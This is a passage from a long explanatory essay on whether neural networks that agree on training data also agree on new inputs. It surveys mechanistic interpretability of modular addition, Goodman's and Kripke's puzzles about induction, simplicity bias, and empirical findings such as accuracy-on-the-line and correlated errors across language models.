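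The algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. The Clock must multiply a's coordinates by b's, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced learned attention with constant attention, the networks switched from Clock to Pizza. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

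In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the same network can look like a Pizza or a Clock depending on which part of its computation one measures. They trained networks with constant attention, which should run the Pizza, but the Clock's formula explained 98% of the variation in the complete scores and the Pizza's only 86%. Most neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which strengthened the correct answer for nearly opposite pairs, as the accompanying pizza does. For the part of the scores that comes from absolute values, the Pizza's formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock's 85%.

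### Whether they are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (May 2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, a number's remainders for moduli that share no factors determine its remainder for their product. To find 8 + 2 with p = 12, one can work with the moduli 3 and 4. The sum leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so it is 1, 4, 7 or 10. It leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, so it is 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 10 because it is the only number on both lists.

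A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use, so the networks need a looser method. McCracken and colleagues found that a neuron with a given frequency is active for a group of answers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Other frequencies pick out different groups, and the correct answer is the one that best fits all the groups. They proved that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest, and the number that trained networks used grew at about that rate. The description fit Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

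They compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all the nearest ones first and which programmers can implement with different data structures. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza could still be different circuits that share a strategy but not every step.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) rejected the distinction between the circuits as well. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' original networks and examined the inputs to the first layer of ReLU neurons. A Clock should have the sum on the rim of a circle at that point, but both networks had the filled disc of midpoints that defines the Pizza, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, and they conclude that the Clock circuit doesn't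 occur naturally. Networks that received a and b side by side, rather than added together, kept a separate circle for each number.

This is strong evidence about the first layer, but it doesn't explain why the measured scores differ, at 0.17 and 0.85. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for its own modular-addition networks, well above the 0.6 cutoff below which Zhong and colleagues call a network a Pizza. But a high value doesn't prove that a network is a Clock, because networks that keep the two numbers separate also have activity that hardly depends on a − b. A good fit to either formula doesn't show which kind a network is, either. The same paper constructed an artificial Pizza and an artificial Clock, and the functions used to describe each one explained 81% of the other.

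Whether two networks run "the same algorithm" therefore depends on the level of description. The researchers broadly agree that the networks use waves of a few frequencies and combine them, but disagree about how much of the remaining detail belongs to the algorithm. Causal abstraction makes this choice explicit, because a researcher can drop or merge variables and still have a correct description. Geiger and colleagues do this with bubble sort. They first leave out the individual comparisons and describe it as a series of passes through the list. They then merge the passes, which leaves only the fact that an unsorted list goes in and a sorted one comes out. At that level bubble sort and merge sort are the same, and the algorithmic view is no different from the extensional one.

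### Networks that rely on different features

Researchers rarely know the complete algorithm an image classifier runs, so some compare mechanisms by which input features the networks use. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) counts two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. For example, changing the background distinguishes a network that recognizes a cow by its shape from one that relies on the grass, because only the second performs worse.

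They added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, so that the box's position revealed the class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box. They then removed the box, moved it at random, or kept it in place and replaced the photograph. Moving the box at random sharply reduced the accuracy of these networks, but adding a randomly placed box did not affect networks trained without boxes.

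The second part of the study concerns the loss landscape, which maps each setting of a network's weights to its error. Lubana and colleagues found curved paths of low error between networks that used the box and networks that didn't, but the straight paths between them passed through higher error, even after reordering neurons to align the networks. They conjecture that two networks rely on different features whenever no straight low-error path connects them, even after accounting for symmetries such as neuron order. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. They also note that the converse has exceptions, since a straight low-error path can sometimes connect networks with different mechanisms.

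The conjecture matters in practice because a network that relies on the box tends to stay on the same side of the ridge, still using the box, when it is trained further on a few clean images with small steps. Lubana and colleagues therefore devised a method that pushes the weights across a ridge. They started with networks trained on data in which 60% of the images had a box and retrained them on 2,500 images without one. The table gives the resulting accuracy, in percent.

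| Test images | Ordinary retraining | Retraining across a ridge |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in its usual place | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random place | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4 | 8.75 |

The two kinds of network differ by less than two percentage points on images without a box and by 50 points on images with a misplaced box. Someone who knew which feature each network used could have predicted the 50-point gap.

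An extensionalist can accept all of this, because the study defines mechanism only by how a network responds to altered inputs. The tests with moved boxes simply use a larger domain. The ridge is better evidence for the algorithmic view, because researchers can find one using only the two sets of weights and the original kind of data, and it can indicate a difference before anyone has tried the altered images.

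### What the view predicts

On this view, two networks that share an algorithm will agree on new inputs as long as both keep running it. This condition may fail, because an alignment that researchers found on familiar inputs may break down on others. Two networks that agree on familiar inputs but run different algorithms will behave differently under some change, such as noise, damage or unfamiliar data. Their top answers need not differ on any input, however, as the Clock and the repaired Pizza show.

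The view also predicts that tasks relying on the same parts of an algorithm will succeed and fail together. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Damaging that mechanism should therefore harm all of these abilities, whereas separate mechanisms could fail one at a time.

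Some results fit the view. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge how pairs of sentences are logically related. Both got more than 99% of the training examples right, but one scored 88% on test examples and the other 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the better network partly followed the algorithm that had generated the labels, and the worse one showed no sign of it. But the researchers knew the test scores before they examined the networks' internals, so their analysis explains the difference in behavior but did not predict it.

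Holders of the view have to choose a level of description in advance to make a real prediction. "It combines several frequencies" predicts that an intact network will add correctly, but not which sums it will get wrong after losing a circle, whereas the Pizza's formula predicts those errors too. If they may choose the level after seeing the outcome, they can call two networks that agree "the same algorithm" and two that disagree "different algorithms", and no result could count against the view.

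## The view that inductive bias decides what happens on new inputs

While the algorithmic view concerns the steps that a trained network runs, a third view concerns the learner that produced the network. Many functions fit any finite set of training examples, so the examples alone can't determine which one training returns. The choice also depends on the learner's inductive bias, which for a neural network includes its architecture, the distribution of its random starting weights and the training procedure. On this view, two networks agree on new inputs when the same bias has led both to similar functions.

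### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman set out the underlying problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the invented word "grue". As Scorzato (2025) defines it in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, an object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. An object can be grue without changing color. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they predict different colors for the first emerald that someone digs up after t.

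David Hume had argued that past regularities don't justify predictions about the future. Goodman accepted this and raised a different puzzle, which he called the new riddle of induction. People treat "all emeralds are green" as a reasonable conjecture and "all emeralds are grue" as a silly one, although the evidence for both is the same. Goodman called predicates like "green", which we can extend to new cases, projectible, and the riddle is to explain what makes a predicate projectible.

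The same construction works for networks. For any trained network f and any finite data set D, we can define a function g that equals f on D and differs from f elsewhere. The training loss measures error on the examples in D, so it depends only on the outputs there and is identical for f and g.

Nor does g have to be an exotic object that no network could compute. Suppose f is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and x* is an input outside D. Choose a direction w such that w·x* differs from w·x for every training input x (almost any direction will do). Let a = w·x*, and choose δ smaller than the gap between a and the nearest training value. Then define

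g(x) = f(x) + (k/δ)·[relu(w·x − a + δ) − 2·relu(w·x − a) + relu(w·x − a − δ)].

The expression in brackets is a narrow tent function that is zero on every training input and equals δ at x*. So g matches f on all of D and differs from it by k at x*, where k can be any number. Three extra neurons are enough to build g from f.

Many training procedures penalize large weights, which can favor f because a narrow tent requires large weights. But this preference for some functions over others isn't evidence from the data that f is right about x*.

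### Why calling g gerrymandered doesn't settle it

Goodman argued that whether a description needs an extra clause depends on the vocabulary. This is a reply to the natural objection that grue and g are contrived because describing either requires one. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the extra clause to define "green", as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise.

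A network's vocabulary is its architecture. The earlier example compared f(x) = relu(x), which takes one neuron, with g(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 1), which takes two. Suppose an engineer builds networks with g as the activation function in place of relu. Now g takes one neuron and f takes several. One way to write it is

f(x) = ⅓·[g(x) + 2g(1 − x) − 2g(−x) − 4g(1 + x) + 2].

At x = 3, for instance, the bracket is −1 + 0 − 0 + 8 + 2 = 9, which gives f(3) = 3. The two functions haven't changed, but f is now the complicated one.

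Scorzato describes an even more general trick, which is to collect all the assumptions of a theory into one new symbol, Ξ, and write the theory as Ξ = 0. Every theory can then be written as a single short equation, so we can't tell which theory is simpler by counting equations or symbols.

This relativity is a bigger problem for a philosopher asking which hypothesis the evidence supports than for an engineer trying to predict what a network will do. The engineer knows the network's architecture and how its weights determine its function, so which functions that architecture favors is an empirical question.

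### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a related doubt in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* defines a function called "quus", where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. A skeptic suggests that this person always meant quus by "plus", so the answer to 68 + 57 that fits their past usage is 5.

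Goodman's riddle is about what the data support, while Kripke's is about what makes it true that a finite system follows one rule rather than another. The skeptic grants complete knowledge of a person's mind and past behavior, but still asks which of these facts makes addition the rule the person follows.

One candidate is the person's disposition to answer 125. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke replies by redefining quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for the person to have any disposition to add. He also rejects the proposal that the person is a machine embodying addition, because a real machine has a finite capacity and can break down, so its physical operation doesn't single out a function with infinitely many inputs. He rejects the appeal to addition as the simpler hypothesis because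 simplicity may be a reason to choose a hypothesis, but it isn't the fact that would make the hypothesis true.

Much of this doubt goes away for a trained network. If the network accepts 68 and 57 as inputs, its weights determine the output, which anyone can check by running it. The doubt returns when someone describes the network with a rule that extends past its inputs, as with Egan's calculator. Infinitely many rules on the whole numbers agree on the 3,481 pairs that the modular-addition networks accept, and the networks' behavior can't show which rule is right for numbers they can't receive.

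### Entrenchment and evolved similarity

Goodman's answer to his riddle was entrenchment. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not, because people have used only "green" in many past predictions. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, because on Goodman's account our habits might reflect an accident of history.

Machine learning has something like entrenchment, in that engineers keep using ReLU neurons and transformers because they worked on earlier problems. This explains why engineers choose an architecture, but not why a network with that architecture generalizes one way rather than another. A newly initialized network has no past predictions of its own that could explain how it generalizes.

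W. V. Quine added a reason to trust our habits. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls the human sense of similarity "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection". Ancestors who grouped green things together predicted more successfully than any who grouped grue things would have. Quine also said that science gradually replaces this inborn sense with theoretical standards of similarity.

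The evolutionary explanation is plausible for people, but it gives only a practical justification. As Buckner points out, it leaves open whether predicates we find unnatural are also projectible. It also doesn't apply to networks, because they have no ancestors that natural selection favored for noticing green. If evolution gave people their sense of similarity, a system with a different origin may well group things differently.

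### Simplicity as an answer

*Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (Deng and Varzi, 2019) describes Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as learning theory's answer to Goodman. It also gives cases where the simplest pattern is a bad one. One classifier appeared to identify criminals from portraits with high accuracy, until critics found that it was detecting whether people frowned. A hiring system trained on records of twenty years of discrimination could predict that women perform worse, because that is the simplest summary of the records.

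Occam's razor also needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Scorzato tries to supply one by requiring the range of uncertainty in a direct measurement to be convex, with no gaps. A single thermometer reading might be 20 ± 1 °C, but never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 °C". If an instrument measures an emerald's color close to time t, with some uncertainty about both the wavelength and the time, the possible results form one box in terms of green and blue. In terms of grue and bleen, the box splits in two, because a green stone is grue just before t and bleen just after. An instrument that measured grue directly would therefore have to be less accurate or detect some additional physical quantity.

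On this proposal, a theory must specify which quantities count as directly measurable. Its complexity is the length of the shortest formulation that keeps the same measurements at the same precision. This rules out the Ξ trick and makes the grue theory longer than the green one.

Scorzato's way of breaking the symmetry is ingenious, but it doesn't answer the question about networks. Scorzato aims to describe which theories scientists accept, and explicitly does not try to show that those theories are more likely to succeed in future. Two image classifiers also take the same pixels and return the same scores, so the rule about measurements doesn't distinguish them. Only the length of their descriptions could, and nothing guarantees that gradient descent ranks functions by that length.

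### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Learning theory also gives a more general answer, that every learner needs some bias and no bias suits all problems. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain them with an example about bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A learner tastes six kinds and has to predict whether the other two are tasty.

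The two untasted kinds can be labeled in four ways, all consistent with the six known labels. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in one. If all four cases are equally likely, its expected error on these two kinds is 50%. This is true whether the learner is sensible, always predicts the opposite of the trend, or ignores the data.

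David Wolpert's 1996 paper *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* compares two ways of choosing a learning algorithm. Cross-validation, a standard method, chooses the algorithm with the lowest error on held-out data, while "anti-cross-validation" chooses the one with the highest. The paper shows that, counting over all possible targets, each method beats the other equally often on inputs outside the training set.

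The count treats every possible labeling as equally likely, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion some readers drew from it, that all learning algorithms are equally good. There are 256 ways to label the eight kinds of oatmeal. If all are equally likely, each label is an independent coin toss, and the six known labels carry no information about the other two. Treating all labelings as equally likely therefore amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and nobody has given a good reason to assume that.

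A procedure that turns data into predictions must still have a bias, and it will fail where that bias is wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate hypotheses that the user chooses. Such a method can be the best relative to that choice, even though no theorem justifies the choice.

Some researchers have tried to find a bias that works everywhere. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues for a universal preference for simplicity that would succeed in "all interesting problem domains". The idea is inspired by Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which considers every pattern a computer could generate.

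An argument by Hilary Putnam, summarized in *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), limits what any such method can achieve. For any computer program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can construct a sequence that the program never learns. We run the program at each step and write down a digit to which it gave a probability of 50% or less. The resulting sequence follows an exact rule that a computer can carry out. A mixture of all computable predictors would learn it, but no computer can run that mixture. So every learner that a computer can run fails on some regular pattern, and a learner still needs a bias even if we consider only orderly worlds.

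### Evidence that networks favor simple functions

For neural networks, the choice of hypotheses explains little about behavior on new inputs, because a large network can represent almost any labeling of its training data. For this reason, Buchholz and Raidl (2022) argue in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* that the VC-dimension, a standard measure of a function set's flexibility, is not meaningful for networks. They look instead at the training process, which rejects functions that fit the data badly and, among those that fit well, tends toward simpler ones even though no explicit rule favors them.

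Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) give the most direct evidence for such a tendency in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They used functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 binary digits describes each function completely. They measured a function's complexity by the compressed length of its string, which is almost zero for a string of zeros and close to the full length for a typical random string.

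They trained networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test half. The networks did much better when the target function was simple.

Mingard and colleagues generated 100 million untrained networks with random weights and recorded which functions they computed. A given simple function came up far more often than a given complex one. Roughly, the probability of a function halved with each additional unit of complexity, while the number of functions doubled. For example, there are about a billion times as many functions of complexity 50 as of complexity 20, but each is about a billionth as likely, so the two levels come up about equally often. Without this bias, almost all the networks would compute complex functions,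 because there are so many more of them.

So far, this is only a correlation between simplicity and success. Better evidence comes from changing the bias while keeping the architecture and data fixed. In tanh networks, increasing the spread of the random initial weights weakens the preference for simple functions. Networks with the wider spread still reached zero training error, but they made considerably more test errors when the target was simple, and usually learned functions more complex than the target. Networks with either spread did badly on very complex targets.

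Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex ones. Mingard and colleagues also combined the frequencies from untrained networks with a measure of how well functions at each level of complexity fit the data. The result matched the main trends in what trained networks learned, so measuring the bias before training helped predict what networks would learn.

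The experiment is limited evidence about unfamiliar inputs because the networks were small and the training and test inputs came from the same set of 128. The prediction also concerned how often networks learn functions of a given complexity, not what a particular network does on a particular input.

More recent work shows that simplicity bias is not universal and does not always help. Researchers have observed it in both shallow networks and deep transformers, but *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as still not fully explained. *Sometimes less is more* (October 2026) cites networks with special activation functions, which are biased toward complex functions instead. It also cites evidence that simplicity bias can be so strong that a network relies only on the simplest feature, and that transformers' strong simplicity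 bias makes them fail on some noisy data sets.

The same preference for simple features that helps on familiar inputs can hurt on others. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes that this preference can lead a network to use spurious features, which are easy to detect but unreliable when the distribution changes. The boxes in Lubana and colleagues' photographs are an example, since a box's position was a simpler clue to the class than the object in the picture. Someone who knew that the learner prefers simple features would have had reason to expect the networks to rely on the boxes.

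### Adversarial examples and a deeper riddle

In these examples, people can see which feature the network should have used. This is harder to judge for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The photograph still looked the same to people, but a network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

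An image that fools one network often fools others with different architectures into giving the same wrong label. This counts against researchers' first assumption, that such errors came from noise that a network had memorized from its own training set. Buckner summarizes two more findings against the noise explanation, which Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new images well. And when the researchers removed the fragile features from the training images, the networks trained on them were harder to fool but less accurate. These features, which people can't see, therefore carry information about the labels.

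Goodman assumed that "grue" is a bad predicate and asked why. Buckner's riddle is deeper because, with adversarial features, it isn't clear whether the predicate is bad. The network might have found a projectible property that human eyes miss, in the way that many birds see colors in plumage that looks dull to us.

The other possibility is that the feature is an artifact, something that the processing method adds to the data. Buckner's example is lens flare. The flare in a photograph gives information about where the light source is, but it isn't part of the scene, and its shape depends on the lens. Someone who relied on it would make good predictions until the camera changed. Because an artifact can pass every test on familiar data, success on such data is poor evidence that a feature is projectible.

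Buckner suggests three ways to tell the difference. Researchers can trace which design choices produce which features, as they did for the checkerboard patterns that some image generators produce. They can train many different kinds of network and check whether the same feature appears in all of them. They can also intervene on the feature in the world. For example, if certain patterns in a protein predict how it folds, changing those patterns should change the fold.

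As Buckner recognizes, the second test works only if the networks differ in whatever produces the artifact, and researchers may not know what that is. Ten networks with the same bias can all extend the data in the same wrong way, and their agreement on a new input would then be evidence of the shared bias rather than of a correct answer.

Some of the apparent strangeness may also come from how researchers asked the question. Zhou and Firestone (2019), whose study Buckner describes, showed people images that look like nonsense and asked them to guess which label a computer would choose. People did better than chance on most of the images. The similarities that the networks detect are therefore not completely foreign to people, though this doesn't settle whether the features that people can't see are artifacts.

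### How mechanism fits in

On this view, two networks' agreement on a finite data set never determines how they behave on other inputs. If they also agree on those inputs, it is because their learners shared an inductive bias, and each network's mechanism is what that bias produced from the data. This fits the finding that changing a network's depth or weight penalty can change which rule it learns from the same examples.

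However, an inductive bias makes some functions more likely than others without narrowing them to one. When Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on the same 64 examples, the networks arrived at many different functions. Networks with the same architecture and training procedure can still give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs if their seeds differ. We can therefore use the bias to predict what a typical network will do, but not which of the likely functions a particular network computes.

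The mechanism includes the effects of the seed. After training, the inductive bias can influence an output only through the weights, so someone who fully understood the mechanism would learn nothing more about the network's behavior from knowing its bias. This is a strong reason to study mechanisms, even if biases explain where they come from.

Researchers usually have only a partial description of a mechanism, checked on a limited set of inputs. Goodman's riddle then applies to the description. "This circuit detects the digit 8" and "this circuit detects the digit 8 unless the corner pixel is bright" may both fit the results of every intervention on images with a black corner. A researcher who prefers the first description for other images must also assume something about which mechanisms training tends to produce.

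## The view that performance in training predicts performance elsewhere

For any trained network, someone can build a second one that matches it on all its training data and gives any chosen output on a new input. Supporters of the fourth view accept this but argue that networks produced by training differ from each other much less than they could. If they are right, a network's accuracy on held-out inputs from the training distribution, which is easy to measure, largely predicts how well it will do elsewhere, and studying its mechanism adds little.

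### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence is a regularity called accuracy-on-the-line, which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) documented in *Accuracy on the Line* using more than 3,000 models. They trained models of many kinds on one distribution, tested each on held-out inputs from that distribution and on inputs from a second one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model.

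The points fell close to a straight line after the researchers rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This function stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. The line has the form

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of similar images. It accounted for 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite images, even though the training images dated from 2002 to 2013 and the new ones from 2016 to 2018.

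Accuracy can drop even when the fit is good. On CIFAR-10.1, another remake of CIFAR-10, a later study estimated a = 0.842 and b = −0.216. With these values, a network with 95% accuracy on the original images should get about 88% of the new ones right, and one with 80% should get about 69%.

The models on the line included deep networks and nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an image by looking up similar training images. Although these mechanisms have little in common, knowing which one a model used would hardly have helped predict its average accuracy. Training for less time, or on as little as 1% of the data, moved models along the line but not off it.

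### Estimating accuracy without labels

Drawing the line requires correct labels for the new inputs, which are often expensive. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They plotted each pair of networks' agreement rate on the new inputs against its agreement rate on the old ones. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and for neural networks the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so an engineer with several networks can estimate their accuracy as follows:

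1. Measure how often each pair agrees on the old inputs and on the new ones.
2. Fit a line to these agreement rates on probit axes, which gives a and b.
3. Put each network's known accuracy on the old inputs into the line.

On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original images, this line gives an estimated accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 87.9% from the line fitted to labeled data.

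A refined version also uses each pair's own agreement on the new inputs. Because the two lines share the same intercept, b cancels when one subtracts one from the other. If A and A′ are the probit-transformed accuracies of two networks and G is their probit-transformed agreement rate, then

½(A_new + A′_new) = G_new + a·[½(A_old + A′_old) − G_old].

The engineer can compute the right side of the equation without new labels. Three networks give three such equations, enough to solve for their three unknown accuracies.

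The refined estimates were off by about two percentage points or less on seven of the eight data sets where the linear relationship held, and by 3.9 points on the other. Treating the agreement rate as the accuracy gave an error of 6 points on CIFAR-10.1. The method also works with saved copies of one network from different stages of its training, with errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on a remake of the larger image set ImageNet.

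On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line implies that two networks that agree on 95% of the old images will agree on about 88.6% of the new ones, so their disagreement rises from 5% to about 11%. Nobody has fully explained why the two lines coincide. They don't coincide for random forests or nearest-neighbor classifiers, so the match isn't a general fact about accurate models.

### Where the predictors fail

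Both studies found exceptions. The best known is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test whether models can detect tumors in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on the new one.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *ODP-Bench*, with 1,444 trained models, 29 sets of new inputs and ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels. They scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the correct order, 0 if its order is unrelated to the correct one, and −1 if it reverses the order. They counted a method as effective on a data set if it scored above 0.7.

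The agreement method passed this mark on 20 of the 29 sets, more than any other method. The table shows some of its successes and failures.

| Data set | What changed | Rank correlation for agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise, fog and blur | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, similar collection process | 1.00 | 5 |
| FMoW | Later satellite images | 0.86 | 4 |
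| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | −0.53 | 1 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | −0.64 | 2 |

The CelebA task is to tell whether a person is blond, and most of the training images show blond women or dark-haired men. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate blond hair with women and so confidently labeled blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence will then overestimate accuracy. A method that relies on agreement between networks would also overestimate it if the networks had all learned this shortcut, because they would agree on the wrong answer.

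To test the explanation, Yu and colleagues predicted accuracy on one category of object at a time in PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and sketches. These subgroups had no strong misleading association, and the methods worked about as well as usual. The small size of a subgroup therefore does not by itself make the methods fail.

Higher accuracy on familiar inputs can also go with lower accuracy elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that this can happen when networks memorize wrong labels and the data have many nuisance features (features irrelevant to the task). To fit a wrong label, a network must use something other than the features that normally determine the label. The extra weight on nuisance features may do little harm on familiar inputs but a lot when those features change.

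Their proof concerns linear classifiers. For example, suppose a classifier gives an input a score of +1, where a positive score means "yes", and puts a weight of 0.02 on each of 100 nuisance features. If each of these features falls by 1 on the new distribution, the score drops by 2 to -1, and the answer becomes "no". With only 10 such features, the score would fall by 0.2 and the answer would stay the same.

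They then fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which an image's region was a misleading clue to its label. When half the labels were noisy and the networks fit all of them, those with higher accuracy on familiar images did worse on new ones. The relationship was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker when the networks had not fit every noisy label, for instance because training stopped early. In a simulated linear version of the problem with a fixed noise rate, adding data raised accuracy on familiar inputs and lowered it on new ones, because a larger data set contains more wrong labels to memorize.

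These failures are less damaging if engineers can spot them in advance. A supporter of the view can point out that engineers can use the agreement line to check for them without labels or any study of mechanism. On Camelyon17, agreement on the old inputs accounted for only 23% of the variation in agreement on the new ones, compared with at least 97% on the six main data sets where accuracy followed a line. But the check requires a sample of the new inputs, so engineers can't use it for a kind of input that nobody has collected yet.

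### Whether language models converge

With language models, researchers can compare individual answers as well as average scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied fifty training runs of Pythia, a family of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size that had shown sudden spikes in training error. Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If answers were spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two runs gave the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

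Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of the seeds at each size gave to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s)·log(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum runs over every possible next token s. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the earlier pair of models that answered "yes" with probabilities of 60% and 90%, the divergence is about 0.45 bits.

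On 4,662 tokens of held-out text, the models went through four phases:

- Until about step 16 of training, they gave nearly equal probability to every token, and the differences between seeds hardly changed.
- Until about step 256, they learned how common each token is and became much more alike.
- Until about step 2,000, they began to use context and quickly grew apart.
- After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

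Prediction error fell throughout, so during the third phase the models improved while becoming less similar. Even at the end of training, they differed more on rare tokens than they had before it began. They also differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the". If the trend with size continues, much larger models may agree closely on ordinary text, but the study included no models with more than 410 million weights.

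Larger models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across another 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

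The overlap was larger for pairs of more accurate models, even after accounting for shared developers and, in the larger set, shared architectures. Some of the overlap may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. When the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the correct answer, and this method counts that agreement as a shared mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports the same trend with a measure that also takes the models' probabilities into account. For each question, it takes the chance that the two models would agree if each sampled one answer independently. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. The similarity score is then

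κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models that give the correct answer the same average probability as the real ones do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong answers. With four options, c_exp is about 81% for two models that give the correct answer an average probability of 90%, and 33% for two that give it 50%. Observed agreement of 87% for the first pair and 53% for the second therefore gives both a score of about 0.3.

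The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. This supports the fourth view better than a line through average scores does, because it concerns individual answers. But the inputs were standard exam-style questions, so the result doesn't show how similar the models are on unfamiliar kinds of input.

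### Predicting failures from the training task

A related argument is that knowing what a model was trained to do can help us predict which inputs it will get wrong. Because language models mainly learn to predict the next word of Internet text, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and better when the correct answer is likely text. They expected the likelihood of the input to have a smaller effect.

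Their tests used tasks with one correct answer, where the answer's probability shouldn't matter. One task was decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

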